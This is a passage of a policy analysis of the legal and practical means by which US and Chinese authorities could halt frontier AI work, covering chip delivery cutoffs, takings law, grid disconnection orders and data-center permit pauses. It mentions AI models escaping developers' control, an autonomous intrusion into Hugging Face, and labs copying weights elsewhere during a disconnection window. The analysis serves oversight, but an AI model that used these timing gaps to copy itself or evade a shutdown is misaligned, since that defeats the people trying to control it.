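A chip cutoff resembles the gold mines' loss of priority in early 1942, because it stops companies from replacing or adding equipment but leaves existing equipment in use. The Board needed a direct order, L-208, to make the mines close. L-208 is also the best historical evidence against Mehra's argument that the Act cannot be used for restriction, because the Board relied on the Second War Powers Act, and Congress used nearly the same wording for the Act's allocation power in 1950. Still, L-208 is weaker support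 for an order meant only to reduce AI, because the Board closed the mines to obtain something else that the military needed.

The mine owners sued for compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The Court of Claims found for several of them, but the Supreme Court reversed. It reasoned that the government had regulated how the owners used their property without occupying the mines or taking the equipment. The restriction was also temporary and imposed in wartime, when the government was demanding much greater sacrifices from soldiers without compensating them for their losses. Justice Harlan dissented. He thought the order had deprived the owners of their mines as completely as a seizure, and that compensation should not depend on whether officials had formally taken possession.

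### Compensation today

The law still treats seizing property differently from regulating it. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property, in that case part of a farmer's raisin crop. If the government seized a lab's accelerators, it would almost certainly owe the market price.

To decide whether a restriction on use or sale is a taking, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). They weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. A short ban on deliveries to one lab would cost Nvidia little, since other customers are waiting for the same chips. A ban on all sales to American data centers would cost it a great deal and give it a serious but uncertain claim. In 2002 the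 Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe as automatically a taking. It has also said that owners of personal property should expect regulation more than landowners should.

The lab would have a weaker claim to compensation than Nvidia for chips it had ordered but not received. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output. The Court held that the government had frustrated the buyer's contract without taking it, and therefore owed the buyer nothing.

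*Central Eureka* would therefore help the government, but less in peacetime, because the Court relied heavily on the war. A long ban on using chips that a lab had already bought would also be more vulnerable to a compensation claim than a ban on deliveries. In either case, compensation would affect the cost of the halt more than its timing, because claims can take years to resolve. The Court ruled on the gold mine owners' claims thirteen years after the Board let the mines reopen.

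### Who would receive the order

Commerce would have a choice of firms, because several handle an accelerator before it reaches a data center.

| Firm | What it does | Can Washington order it to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD | Design accelerators and sell them | Yes, if the legal basis holds |
| Broadcom | Helps Google design TPUs and get them made | Yes, on the same condition |
| Google | Designs TPUs, uses many itself and supplies others | Yes, but it may be both supplier and customer |
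| Server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Foxconn | Assemble chips into working machines | Yes for American firms and plants; not directly for foreign plants |
| TSMC in Taiwan | Manufactures most advanced accelerators | Not directly |
| TSMC in Arizona | Manufactures some of them | Yes, on the same condition |

If a lab depends on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia is the simplest company to order to stop deliveries. But Nvidia often sells to a server maker, which sells to a cloud company, which rents to a lab, so it may not know which lab will use a given chip. The government has no register to check, though several proposals would create one. An order to Nvidia alone would also not cover most of the chips at New Carlisle, because Amazon designed them. For Google's lab, the government would have to order Google to stop supplying itself. An order to Broadcom would add some outside control, because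 Google could not quickly replace Broadcom.

TSMC makes accelerators for nearly all these designers, so halting its production would affect the whole industry. But it takes several months to manufacture an advanced chip, package it with memory and build it into a server. If TSMC began no new chips after today, deliveries could continue into the spring. An order to the server makers and cloud companies would take effect much sooner, because they handle the finished machines.

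A Defense Production Act order would not bind the factories in Taiwan, but the government could order Nvidia not to accept their output for American customers. Production in Arizona is not yet fully domestic. When TSMC began making Nvidia's Blackwell chips there in October 2025, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

Most accelerators enter the United States through customs, either as chips or inside servers. Customs officers can hold a shipment, but they need a law that makes the import illegal. IEEPA applies more clearly to imports than to a cloud contract between two American companies, because a purchase from a Taiwanese manufacturer is plainly foreign commerce. The president would still need a foreign threat to justify the order.

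Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 also lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, after an investigation that can take the Commerce Department 270 days. Commerce opened one on semiconductors in April 2025, and President Trump used it in January 2026 to impose a tariff on some advanced chips, with an exemption for American data centers. A new president might be able to build on that investigation, but it was mainly about dependence on foreign factories, whereas a halt would restrict imports because of what American companies could do with the chips.

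### Why a cutoff works slowly

Even if every supplier obeyed on the first day, a lab would keep the accelerators it already had. A hypothetical lab that has 1 million accelerators and planned to add 100,000 a month would still have 1 million after a six-month cutoff, which is 62.5% of the 1.6 million it had planned. After ten months, it would have half of what it had planned. A lab that starts with S accelerators and expected to add F a month would have S / (S + Ft) of its planned total after a cutoff of t months.

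A strict cutoff would also block replacements for chips that fail. According to Meta's 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, and faults in their memory caused another 72. If each of these had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would be lost per year. The true rate is lower because technicians can often restart or repair a chip, so assuming 9% would overstate the effect of a cutoff.

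| Length of cutoff | Accelerators planned | Share left if none fail | Share left if 9% a year fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 million | 62.5% | 60% |
| 12 months | 2.2 million | 45% | 41% |
| 24 months | 3.4 million | 29% | 24% |

Stopping deliveries has a somewhat stronger effect if the undelivered chips are faster than the ones the lab already has. If each new chip were twice as fast, the lab would have 45% of its planned computing power after six months instead of 62.5%.

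Real deliveries are roughly this size. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, over about a year. Nvidia counts each Blackwell package as two GPUs, so it shipped around 250,000 packages a month to all its customers combined. Also in October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would use up to 1 million of Google's TPUs and expected more than a gigawatt of that capacity in 2026.

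Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s in use at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Ironwood, then Google's newest TPU, has a little over twice the H100's peak speed. If Anthropic had been due to receive 1 million Ironwoods evenly over the following year, a six-month cutoff of TPUs would, by a rough estimate, have left it with about half the computing it expected. The effect would have been smaller if Anthropic had been due fewer than 1 million TPUs, which was the maximum, or if some of them were older models. It would have been larger if the cutoff had also covered the other suppliers from which Anthropic was expecting chips.

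A lab with half the computing it expected would still have a great deal. By Barnett's estimate of what a frontier training run needs, a lab with a million accelerators could keep several runs going at once. It could also serve fewer customers and use more of its machines for training. Better methods would offset part of the loss. At the lowest rate of improvement that Barnett reports, threefold a year, the lab's million accelerators could do as much after six months as 1.7 million could at the start.

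A chip cutoff would be most useful in a halt that lasted years, or as a precaution against a lab that tried to rebuild after losing its cloud provider. In the first few months it might have no visible effect, because some companies already have more chips than they can use. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that he had chips in inventory he could not plug in because he lacked powered buildings to put them in.

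## Cutting off or refusing electricity in the United States

Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of their computers, so no outside cloud provider can shut those computers down, and stopping chip deliveries would leave them running. But the companies buy much of their electricity from utilities. A utility can disconnect a data center by opening a switch, and it has no AI business of its own to protect.

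In 2026, federal and Texas officials created procedures for disconnecting large data centers from the public grid, and the governors of New York and Texas delayed new data centers. These officials were worried about blackouts, electricity bills and water, and none of them was trying to stop AI.

### The May 2026 order to PJM

PJM Interconnection operates the high-voltage grid for more than 67 million people in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. Its territory includes the data centers of Northern Virginia and Amazon's New Carlisle campus. On Sunday, May 17, 2026, PJM asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright for an emergency order because a heat wave had arrived while many power plants and lines were out of service for maintenance. It expected to have less than 5,800 megawatts in reserve at Monday's peak. Wright issued the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) on Monday.

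He relied on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. It applies during any war in which the United States is engaged, or when the energy secretary determines that there is an emergency because of "a sudden increase in the demand for electric energy", a shortage of electricity, a shortage of equipment to generate or transmit it, a shortage of fuel or water for power plants, or "other causes". The secretary may require whatever "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" he thinks will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest. He does not have to give notice or hold a hearing first.

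Wright's order let PJM tell data centers and other large customers to run their backup generators. PJM could do this only as a last resort, just before or during a level 3 energy emergency alert, when grid operators start cutting off ordinary customers. Once a data center runs on its own generators, the utility can send the electricity the data center would have used to homes and hospitals. *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* (Zhang, 2026) described this as curtailing data centers, which is accurate in that they would draw less power from the grid, but their computers would stay on.

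An instruction to New Carlisle would have passed through several companies. Wright had authorized PJM to act, and PJM could call on American Electric Power (AEP), which owns the transmission lines, and AEP's local utility, Indiana Michigan Power. The utility would then have told Amazon to switch to its generators. Anthropic would not have received an instruction. The federal order also bound the generators' operators directly, so Amazon would have violated it by refusing. When PJM introduced the procedure, it warned that it would need to coordinate with the states, because they regulate how utilities treat retail customers in an emergency.

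The order exempted generators that serve a critical need, such as those at defense sites, hospitals, 911 call centers, air traffic control, water plants, gas pipelines and "other similar facilities". A cloud company might claim this exemption for a building that hosts hospital records, but would struggle to claim it for a campus that mostly trains and runs Claude. The order expired just before midnight on May 20.

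PJM was more specific in its next request, *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026), sent on June 27. It defined a large load as one drawing at least 50 megawatts at a single connection point. PJM's new procedure gives such customers 15 minutes to bring their generators online. PJM also asked Wright to make clear that utilities could help by "disconnecting large loads from utility source powers", which would presumably start the generators whether or not the customer cooperated. Wright granted the request and signed an extension on July 3. The extension lets PJM call on utilities to carry out the order but does not mention disconnection.

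The procedure that PJM (2026) presented in June works as follows:

1. PJM obtains a section 202(c) order. Without one, the rest of the procedure for backup generators does not apply.
2. PJM uses its ordinary tools, which include paying customers to use less and appealing to the public.
3. PJM warns large customers to prepare their generators, then tells them to switch.
4. If that is not enough, PJM lowers the voltage on the grid and finally has utilities cut off ordinary customers.

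PJM had little information to plan with at first. In April, it was still asking its utilities how many megawatts of demand they could move to backup generators, and how quickly (PJM, 2026).

### Seventeen orders in ten months

The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists 17 orders and extensions, issued between January and October, that let grid operators call on backup generators at large customers.

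| Grid operator | Area | When the orders applied in 2026 | Orders and extensions | Used on data centers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | Mid-Atlantic, parts of the Midwest and South | Jan. 26–Feb. 2; May 18–20; June 30–July 7; July 14–21; Sept. 1–8; Sept. 17–18; Oct. 13–16 | 9 | No, as of October 15 |
| Duke Energy | The Carolinas | Jan. 26–Feb. 3; Sept. 3–8; Sept. 18–21 | 4 | Unclear |
| Southwest Power Pool (SPP) | Central states | July 20–21; July 26–Aug. 10 | 3 | Unclear |
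| Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) | Most of Texas | Jan. 24–27 | 1 | Unclear |

PJM has never used its power to order data centers onto their backup generators. Souder (2026), who runs system operations at PJM, wrote in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* on October 15 that the Department of Energy had just granted the power for the ninth time that year and that PJM had not yet used it. PJM came closest on July 2, when demand reached a record of about 168,000 megawatts and conditions that evening "nearly compelled" it to give the order, according to the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026).

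What happened elsewhere is less clear. SPP declared a level 3 alert on July 20, the day it received the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-36* (2026), but the order took effect one minute before midnight, and the alert may have ended by then. Some backup generators ran in Florida in February, according to a department announcement reproduced in Certrec's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026), but they may not have belonged to data centers. The 15-minute switch therefore remains a target that PJM has yet to test in a real emergency.

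The department has shown that it can issue these orders quickly. ERCOT asked for the first one on January 24, during a winter storm, and had the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* (2026) by 7:34 that evening. SPP did not put its July 26 request in writing, according to the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-37* (2026), which Wright issued the same day. Two days before the January order, he wrote to grid operators about using backup generation in emergencies, so the department was expecting such requests.

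Wright has also interpreted "emergency" broadly. The January order was for Texas, but in it he found an emergency "this winter across the continental United States". A temporary order can also become a long one if the secretary keeps renewing it. Wright has used successive orders under the same section to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open past the May 2025 closing date its owner had planned, and the latest lasts until February 12, 2027.

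Courts have little chance to stop a short order, because a company that objects must ask the department to reconsider before it can go to a federal appeals court. Most of the backup-generator orders expired within about a week.

### Why the computers would keep running

Even a generous reading of section 202(c) would not easily cover an AI halt. If officials feared that a model in training at New Carlisle might escape its developers' control, the grid could still have plenty of electricity. The secretary might rely on "other causes", but that phrase ends a list of problems with supplying electricity, and a court would probably read it as covering only similar problems. The government would have some support for a broader reading, because the D.C. Circuit read a vague phrase at the end of a list broadly in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

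The secretary could instead cite a war, and then he would not need to find a shortage. He would still be limited to the measures in the Act, which lets him require people to generate, deliver, exchange or transmit electricity. An order to send New Carlisle's electricity to someone else makes sense if others are short of it, but otherwise the secretary would be using a power to require deliveries in order to forbid one.

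Backup generators are a more practical problem, because with them a cutoff from the grid may not interrupt a training run at all. A data center's batteries carry the load for the few minutes the generators take to start. Gibson Dunn's *DOE’s Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers’ Backup Power* (2026) advises clients that grid operators can now compel private generators into service with the Department of Energy's approval. A halt would instead require an order to leave the generators off.

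Backup generators could run the computers only as long as their fuel lasted. Operators commonly keep enough diesel for one or two days at full load. A 2-megawatt diesel generator burns about 140 gallons an hour at full power, or 70 gallons per megawatt-hour. If New Carlisle had generators for its entire 1,037 megawatts, they would burn about 73,000 gallons an hour, or 1.7 million gallons a day. A tanker truck carries around 8,000 gallons, so the campus would need about nine deliveries an hour to keep running, which few suppliers could sustain for long.

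But Anthropic could run only a quarter of the chips, which would make two days of fuel last about eight. Those chips would be equivalent to almost 120,000 H100s, more than the 100,000 GPUs at the top of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. Running them would also take only two or three fuel trucks an hour. A campus built for training may have fewer generators, since a lab can restart an interrupted run from a checkpoint. In that case, a cutoff would stop some of the machines immediately.

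Diesel generators would therefore delay a shutdown by days, or perhaps weeks if fuel deliveries continued. A government could shorten the delay by ordering suppliers to stop deliveries, if it had the legal authority. Behind-the-meter power plants, which are built on a customer's own site as its main source of electricity, are a greater obstacle because those that burn gas can run for as long as a pipeline supplies them.

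The grid also limits how abruptly utilities could cut off many data centers. On July 22, data centers in Northern Virginia suddenly stopped drawing power, cutting demand by 3.8 gigawatts. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) reports that this was the largest such event in PJM's history. When demand falls that fast, power plants briefly produce more than customers use, which raises voltage and frequency and can force other equipment to shut down. PJM is now considering "ride-through" standards, which would require data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances.

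PJM has about 11,000 megawatts of data centers, so the July event was equivalent to losing roughly a third of them. Disconnecting New Carlisle alone would unbalance the grid much as the sudden loss of a large power plant does, but in the opposite direction, and grid operators are prepared to handle that. They would probably want to disconnect all the large AI sites one at a time over several hours, while power plants reduced their output. That is still fast compared with a chip cutoff, but the last labs disconnected would have time to copy their files.

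### Texas can disconnect a large load

Texas goes further than the federal government by letting utilities cut off data centers without relying on backup generators. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, applies to customers that draw 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect to ERCOT's grid from January 2026 onward must install shutoff equipment. Their utility may disconnect them when ERCOT orders power cuts to save the grid, Utility Dive reported. Critical customers are exempt. Texas legislators wanted to avoid a repeat of February 2021, when a winter storm left millions of homes without power while nearby factories kept running.

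The shutoff equipment would be useful in a halt, because finding out which switch isolates which customer is one of the slower parts of any power cutoff. But data centers that connected before 2026 do not have to install it, and the law allows disconnection only in a grid emergency. The law also creates a program that pays large customers to use less power on at least 24 hours' notice, but that would be far too slow for a halt, and companies could decline to join.

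The first big dispute over Senate Bill 6 concerned a 260-megawatt data center in Armstrong County, in the Texas Panhandle. Crusoe, a company that builds AI data centers, was developing it in partnership with Google and wanted to connect it behind the meter of an existing 265.5-megawatt wind farm, Goodnight Wind. The data center would use the wind power first, and the grid would supply or absorb the difference. Another Crusoe data center, of 265 megawatts, already had approval to do the same. Under the law, such arrangements need approval from the Public Utility Commission of Texas.

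White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* explains the commission's July 24, 2026 order. When ERCOT declares an emergency, the new data center must disconnect completely from the grid within 30 minutes, without compensation. ERCOT should give at least an hour's notice "when practicable". Under this order and the earlier approval, ERCOT can require the two data centers to give up a total of 525.5 megawatts, almost twice what the wind farm can produce.

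The developers called this double-counting. They argued that the law lets the commission make up only for the electricity the grid loses when a data center takes over a generator. ERCOT answered that companies could then pair a huge data center with a token generator and keep most of the data center running in an emergency. The commission agreed with ERCOT. It reasoned that if only one data center shut down, the other would use the wind farm's output and none would reach the grid.

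Crusoe also objected that a 30-minute shutdown could cause hardware failures across its servers and lose data. The commission replied that the needs of the grid came first, and that the developers had accepted this risk in exchange for a faster connection. That reply would help a government only against companies that had accepted such a condition. Owners of older sites had not, so their complaints about damage would be stronger in court.

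Half an hour is enough time to save a checkpoint, so lost data is a weak reason to refuse. It is also enough time for a lab to copy its weights elsewhere, so in a halt, an order to disconnect the electricity would need to come with an order to block the network.

The same site, in Armstrong County, shows how a lab could avoid a grid order. Developers are building 933 megawatts of gas turbines there, enough to supply a campus nearly as large as New Carlisle. The turbines will not connect to ERCOT's grid, so ERCOT could not cut off anything that runs on them. To stop them, Texas would have to act through the company's permits or its gas supplier. The 30-minute rule is meant to make data centers easier to switch off, but White & Case suggest that it may encourage developers to build sites that never use the grid, which ERCOT could not disconnect.

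### Refusing new connections

A government may be able to block new data centers even if it cannot easily switch off working ones. On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to pause permits for large data centers when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62.

Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Environmental Conservation must set aside applications to build or expand any data center that can use 50 megawatts or more. The pause applies to discretionary permits, which officials have some freedom to refuse. Applications the department had already declared complete may proceed, as may routine registrations and anything that needs only local government approval. A developer could also try to stay below 50 megawatts, although buildings on neighboring plots count as one site. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses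 DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) notes that the order excludes facilities used mainly for research or education, including the state's Empire AI consortium.

Hochul relied on her control over state agencies and on the State Environmental Quality Review Act, which makes agencies study the environmental effects of what they approve. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service completes a statewide study of how data centers affect energy demand, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities. Her press release described a pause of up to a year, but Phillips Lytle (2026), a New York law firm, points out that the order contains no deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) says a related proceeding on grid connections is due to include a technical conference by December 31, 2026, and a white paper by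 February 12, 2027.

The legislature had already passed a broader bill on June 4 that would impose a one-year pause on state permits for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more. A statute would be harder to challenge than the governor's order. New York law sets deadlines for the environmental department to decide on permits, and a developer could argue that a governor cannot suspend those deadlines by executive order. Nobody appears to have sued on that basis.

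The next day, President Trump called the pause a "terrible decision", described data centers as "LIQUID GOLD" and told New York to reverse course immediately (Stan, 2026, *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*). Hochul refused within hours. Trump had no obvious way to overrule her, since states decide whether to issue their own environmental permits.

In Texas, Abbott delayed far more projects with an August 3 letter telling the utility commission and ERCOT to audit every data center waiting to connect to the grid. He complained that some had ignored an earlier survey about their water and power use. Each project must now disclose its funding, planned sources of electricity, water use, dealings with local residents, and who owns or controls it. ERCOT announced the same day that it would postpone the next phase of Batch Zero, its new process for studying many connection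 requests together, from August 7 until the audit was finished. ERCOT had more than 233 gigawatts of pending requests from large customers, equivalent to over 200 campuses the size of New Carlisle, although developers will never build many of these projects.

White & Case says that Abbott's letter changed no policy and imposed no new requirements on what developers may build. The letter still delayed developers, because no project in the process could advance until ERCOT resumed its work. The audit could also help with a later halt, because if Texas knows who controls each planned site, it can more easily tell which ones a frontier lab intends to use.

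Both pauses took effect as soon as the governors acted, but a pause on new sites slows an AI company only gradually. A project still waiting for permits in July 2026 might have been two or more years from running any computers. The working campuses in Indiana and Tennessee were unaffected, and developers can apply for permits in other states. A nationwide pause would have a larger effect because labs plan to expand quickly. It would also strengthen a chip cutoff, because a lab that obtained more accelerators would have no new sites to run them at.

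### Federal and state authority over utilities

The Federal Power Act divides control of electricity between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates high-voltage transmission across state lines and wholesale sales, in which the buyer resells the power. States regulate local distribution and retail sales, in which the buyer uses the power. A data center is a retail customer, and state law normally requires its utility to serve it on approved terms. A utility that disconnected Amazon merely because a federal official asked would therefore probably break state law.

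Very large data centers complicate the division because they often connect directly to high-voltage lines. In October 2025, Wright directed FERC to consider a national rule for connecting loads of more than 20 megawatts to the interstate transmission system. He wanted data centers to connect faster, and states worried that FERC would take over their decisions. In June 2026, FERC ordered New York's grid operator and transmission owners to review and justify how they connect large loads, according to Phillips Lytle. A month later, Hochul paused state environmental permits for many of the same projects. FERC can make New York's grid connections fairer or quicker, but it cannot issue those permits.

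The newest federal rules concern who goes without power in a shortage. FERC has approved one for SPP's territory that lets a data center connect before its own generation or the necessary grid upgrades are ready, if it agrees to let SPP reduce its power in emergencies (Certrec, *FERC Approves SPP Non-Firm, Large-Load Transmission Service*). In July, PJM's board proposed its own curtailment plan for data centers (Howland, 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*). The plan is part of a wider set of changes to how PJM connects large customers and buys generating capacity for them (Patel, 2026, *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*).

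These rules, like Texas's, make interruption a condition of service. They would help with a halt by getting companies used to being disconnected and making sure the equipment works. But they give a grid operator no reason to interrupt a data center when there is enough electricity.

FERC has little authority over rates and connections on Texas's ERCOT grid because the grid lies within one state. A federal halt that relied on FERC's ordinary rules would therefore miss one of the largest concentrations of planned data centers. A halt under an emergency statute might still reach them, since the January order showed that Section 202(c) applies in ERCOT.

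### What an AI halt would need

No electricity law plainly lets a government cut power to a working data center because of the AI it runs. *Youngstown* prevents the president from ordering utilities to do so without authorization from Congress. Two federal laws might support an order in particular circumstances.

The narrower law is section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015. It lets the energy secretary order emergency measures to protect the grid if the president declares a grid security emergency. An order lasts up to 15 days and can be renewed. The threat must be a physical attack, a solar storm, an electromagnetic pulse or a "malicious act using electronic communication". If hackers were using a model to attack the grid's control systems, the secretary could plausibly order a utility to disconnect the data center running it. The law would not cover a model that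 threatened something other than the grid. If the model were acting without human direction, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face in July, a court would have to decide whether software can commit a malicious act.

The Defense Production Act is broader. Presidents have delegated its power to allocate energy, including electricity and natural gas, to the energy secretary. An allocation order could in principle cover New Carlisle's grid connection and the gas turbines in Armstrong County. President Clinton used the Act in January 2001 to make suppliers keep selling natural gas to a California utility that could no longer pay reliably. But an order to withhold energy from a lab, rather than supply it, would meet the same objections as an order to withhold chips.

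States have more freedom because they do not need a specific grant of power from the US Constitution to regulate businesses within their borders. Indiana's legislature could pass a law requiring utilities to disconnect data centers that trained models above a certain size. Opponents would argue that the law burdened interstate commerce, and Congress could override it. The law would also stop only the part of Rainier that is in Indiana. New York's governor has already imposed a pause on new sites without a new statute, by basing it on environmental review. A pause whose stated purpose was to slow AI would be harder to defend, since the state's study covers water, noise and energy demand but not the dangers of the models.

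A federal law written to cut off electricity for dangerous AI activity would have to differ from section 202(c). It would let officials act on a finding of such activity, even without an electricity shortage. It would bind utilities and site owners directly, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress cannot make state officials carry out a federal program. It would also override utilities' duty to serve and protect utilities from customer lawsuits.

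The law would also have to cover generators, batteries and on-site power plants, or the lab could keep running without the utility. Requiring shutoff equipment at existing sites, as Texas does at new ones, would make a cutoff faster. Officials would need to leave enough power for cooling, fire protection and security, and to coordinate with the grid operator so that the cutoff did not cause the kind of disturbance that PJM experienced in July. In a building with many tenants, they would do better to order the building's operator to turn off the lab's machines, and cut the power only if the operator refused.

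Congress has not passed a law directing utilities to cut off or refuse electricity to enforce an AI halt. In 2021, utilities in several Chinese provinces cut off power to cryptocurrency miners because the government wanted to eliminate the industry. An American utility that received a similar request today would first have to ask which law required it to comply.

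## Direct orders to AI companies and cloud providers in China

In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, gave orders to Didi, the country's largest ride-hailing company, within days of its share listing in New York. It also gave orders to the app stores that distributed Didi's software. The case concerned personal data rather than AI, but it is relevant to enforcing a halt both through orders to a company and through orders to the businesses that distribute its software.

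### The order against Didi

Lawfare recounts that Didi went public on June 30, 2021, although regulators had reportedly warned it not to. On the evening of Friday, July 2, the Cyberspace Administration of China's Cybersecurity Review Office announced a review and barred Didi from registering new users until the review ended. The notice, as given in DigiChina's *CAC Announces ‘Cybersecurity Review’ of Ride-Hailing Giant Didi, Just After Its IPO* (2021), is two sentences long. It cites the National Security Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the Cybersecurity Review Measures, but does not accuse Didi of breaking any of them.

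On Sunday the Administration ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app. The order applied to the stores of Apple and the big Chinese phone makers, and alleged serious violations in the handling of personal information without giving details, according to BusinessLIVE's *China regulator slams brakes on Didi ride-hailing app amid probe* (2021). Axios' *Chinese officials remove DiDi from app stores after filing IPO* (2021) reported that Didi said it had already halted registrations. The removal therefore added little to the first order, except that existing customers could no longer reinstall the app on a new phone. The following Friday, the Administration banned downloads of 25 more Didi apps, including the version for businesses (Chan, 2021, *Didi warns of ‘adverse impact’ after 25 apps are removed*).

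Neither order stopped the business. DiDi (2021) told investors that everything except new registrations was operating normally. State broadcaster CGTN reported in *China launches cybersecurity review into ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing* (2021) that the review could finish within 45 working days, or by early September 2021, but the Administration did not announce a penalty until July 21, 2022. It fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and fined the company's two top executives 1 million yuan each. Didi publicly accepted the penalty and did not sue. It resumed registrations on January 16, 2023, 563 days after the first notice.

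The review had a weak legal basis. The Review Measures then in force covered critical infrastructure operators' purchases of network equipment and services, not share listings. A revision that took effect in February 2022 required internet platforms with data on more than a million users to seek a review before listing abroad. The US Commerce Department also relied on a strained reading of a law when it wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, but a customer sued within two weeks.

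A similar order could close ByteDance's chatbot Doubao to new users over a weekend, but it would not affect existing users or any training. The case also shows that a company with enough money at stake will sometimes ignore an informal warning, at least until a formal order follows.

### Powers over public services

Officials have clearer powers over AI services than they had over Didi's listing. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in effect since August 2023, require a company whose service could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. In practice, the regulator's provincial and national offices examine a model before its public launch, so registration works much like a license. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, officials can order it to suspend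 the service.

The Measures rest partly on the Cybersecurity Law, an amended version of which took effect on January 1, 2026. Library of Congress' *China* (2026) describes the amendment as affirming state support for AI and raising fines. The new Article 20, translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, provides for state support of AI research and calls for stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not create a license for training or a power to stop it. The maximum fine for failing to protect a network is now 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), a negligible amount for a company like Alibaba. Officials can impose far more serious penalties by suspending a violator's business, closing its website or app, or revoking its license.

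Another provision lets officials restrict network communications in a particular area during a major public-security emergency, with the State Council's approval. Before the law existed, the authorities cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months after the July 2009 riots. Such a cutoff around a data center would block its users and remote staff but leave the chips running.

In 2026 the government added rules on AI services that imitate human companions. The rules took effect on July 15 and cover bots that offer sustained emotional interaction, but not workplace assistants, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). By that date, Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen had withdrawn all of their features for building custom agents, and Tencent had removed a similar feature in June. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized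 AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry observer who said the companies may also have wanted to stop spending on features that earned little. Even so, they seem to have stopped more than they were required to, as Anthropic did in June.

The Administration also still uses app stores. During a 2026 campaign against AI misuse, it dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, and the Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo app stores rechecked apps they already listed (Xinhua, 2026, *China cracks down on AI misuse*).

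### Powers over training

None of this clearly covers a model that has no users. An April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures mentioned developing generative AI as well as offering it to the public, but the law firm Han Kun (2023) explains that the final version excludes research and internal use. DeepSeek can therefore train a model for months before it has to register anything under the Measures. According to Compliance Week, regulators collect information about training data and algorithms when they inspect a service, which happens after the model has been built.

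One set of rules covers some research before release. Trial measures on ethics review, which the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other agencies brought into force in December 2023, require outside experts to check certain projects, including work on algorithms that can mobilize public opinion and on highly autonomous decision systems for uses that endanger safety or health. An ethics committee can suspend a project, but the committee usually belongs to the organization doing the research. To halt research this way, officials would usually have to get the lab's own committee to suspend the work.

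China's Emergency Response Law gives the authorities stronger powers. After an accident or disaster, a government may restrict the use of equipment, close premises and stop business activities that could make the harm worse. In a public-security emergency, it may also control buildings, equipment and electricity supplies in a designated area. These powers are broad enough to stop a training run at a data center. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* reports that the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

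If a lab's model had escaped and was attacking hospitals, officials could plausibly use the law immediately. They would have a weaker case against a training run that might produce a dangerous model, because most of these powers apply once an emergency has occurred. A Chinese court would be unlikely to stop them, but a ministry might find it harder to persuade another agency to help.

The National Security Law of 2015 provides for reviews of key technologies and lets authorities restrict companies' rights in a declared state of emergency or war. It leaves most details to other laws, such as the National Defense Mobilization Law, which allows the state to requisition civilian facilities. Legislators considered a revision of the mobilization law for the second time in August 2026, and the revision would add rules on the collection and use of data (Xinhua, 2026, *China mulls road safety law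 revisions, law against cross-border corruption*).

China has no general AI law that would fill the gap. The State Council promised faster work on one in its 2026 plan, according to China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan*. Two Chinese legal scholars interviewed for China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) preferred to regulate particular sectors first and pass a national law once conditions allow. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends "circuit breakers" under human control, but it is nonbinding, according to Compliance Week.

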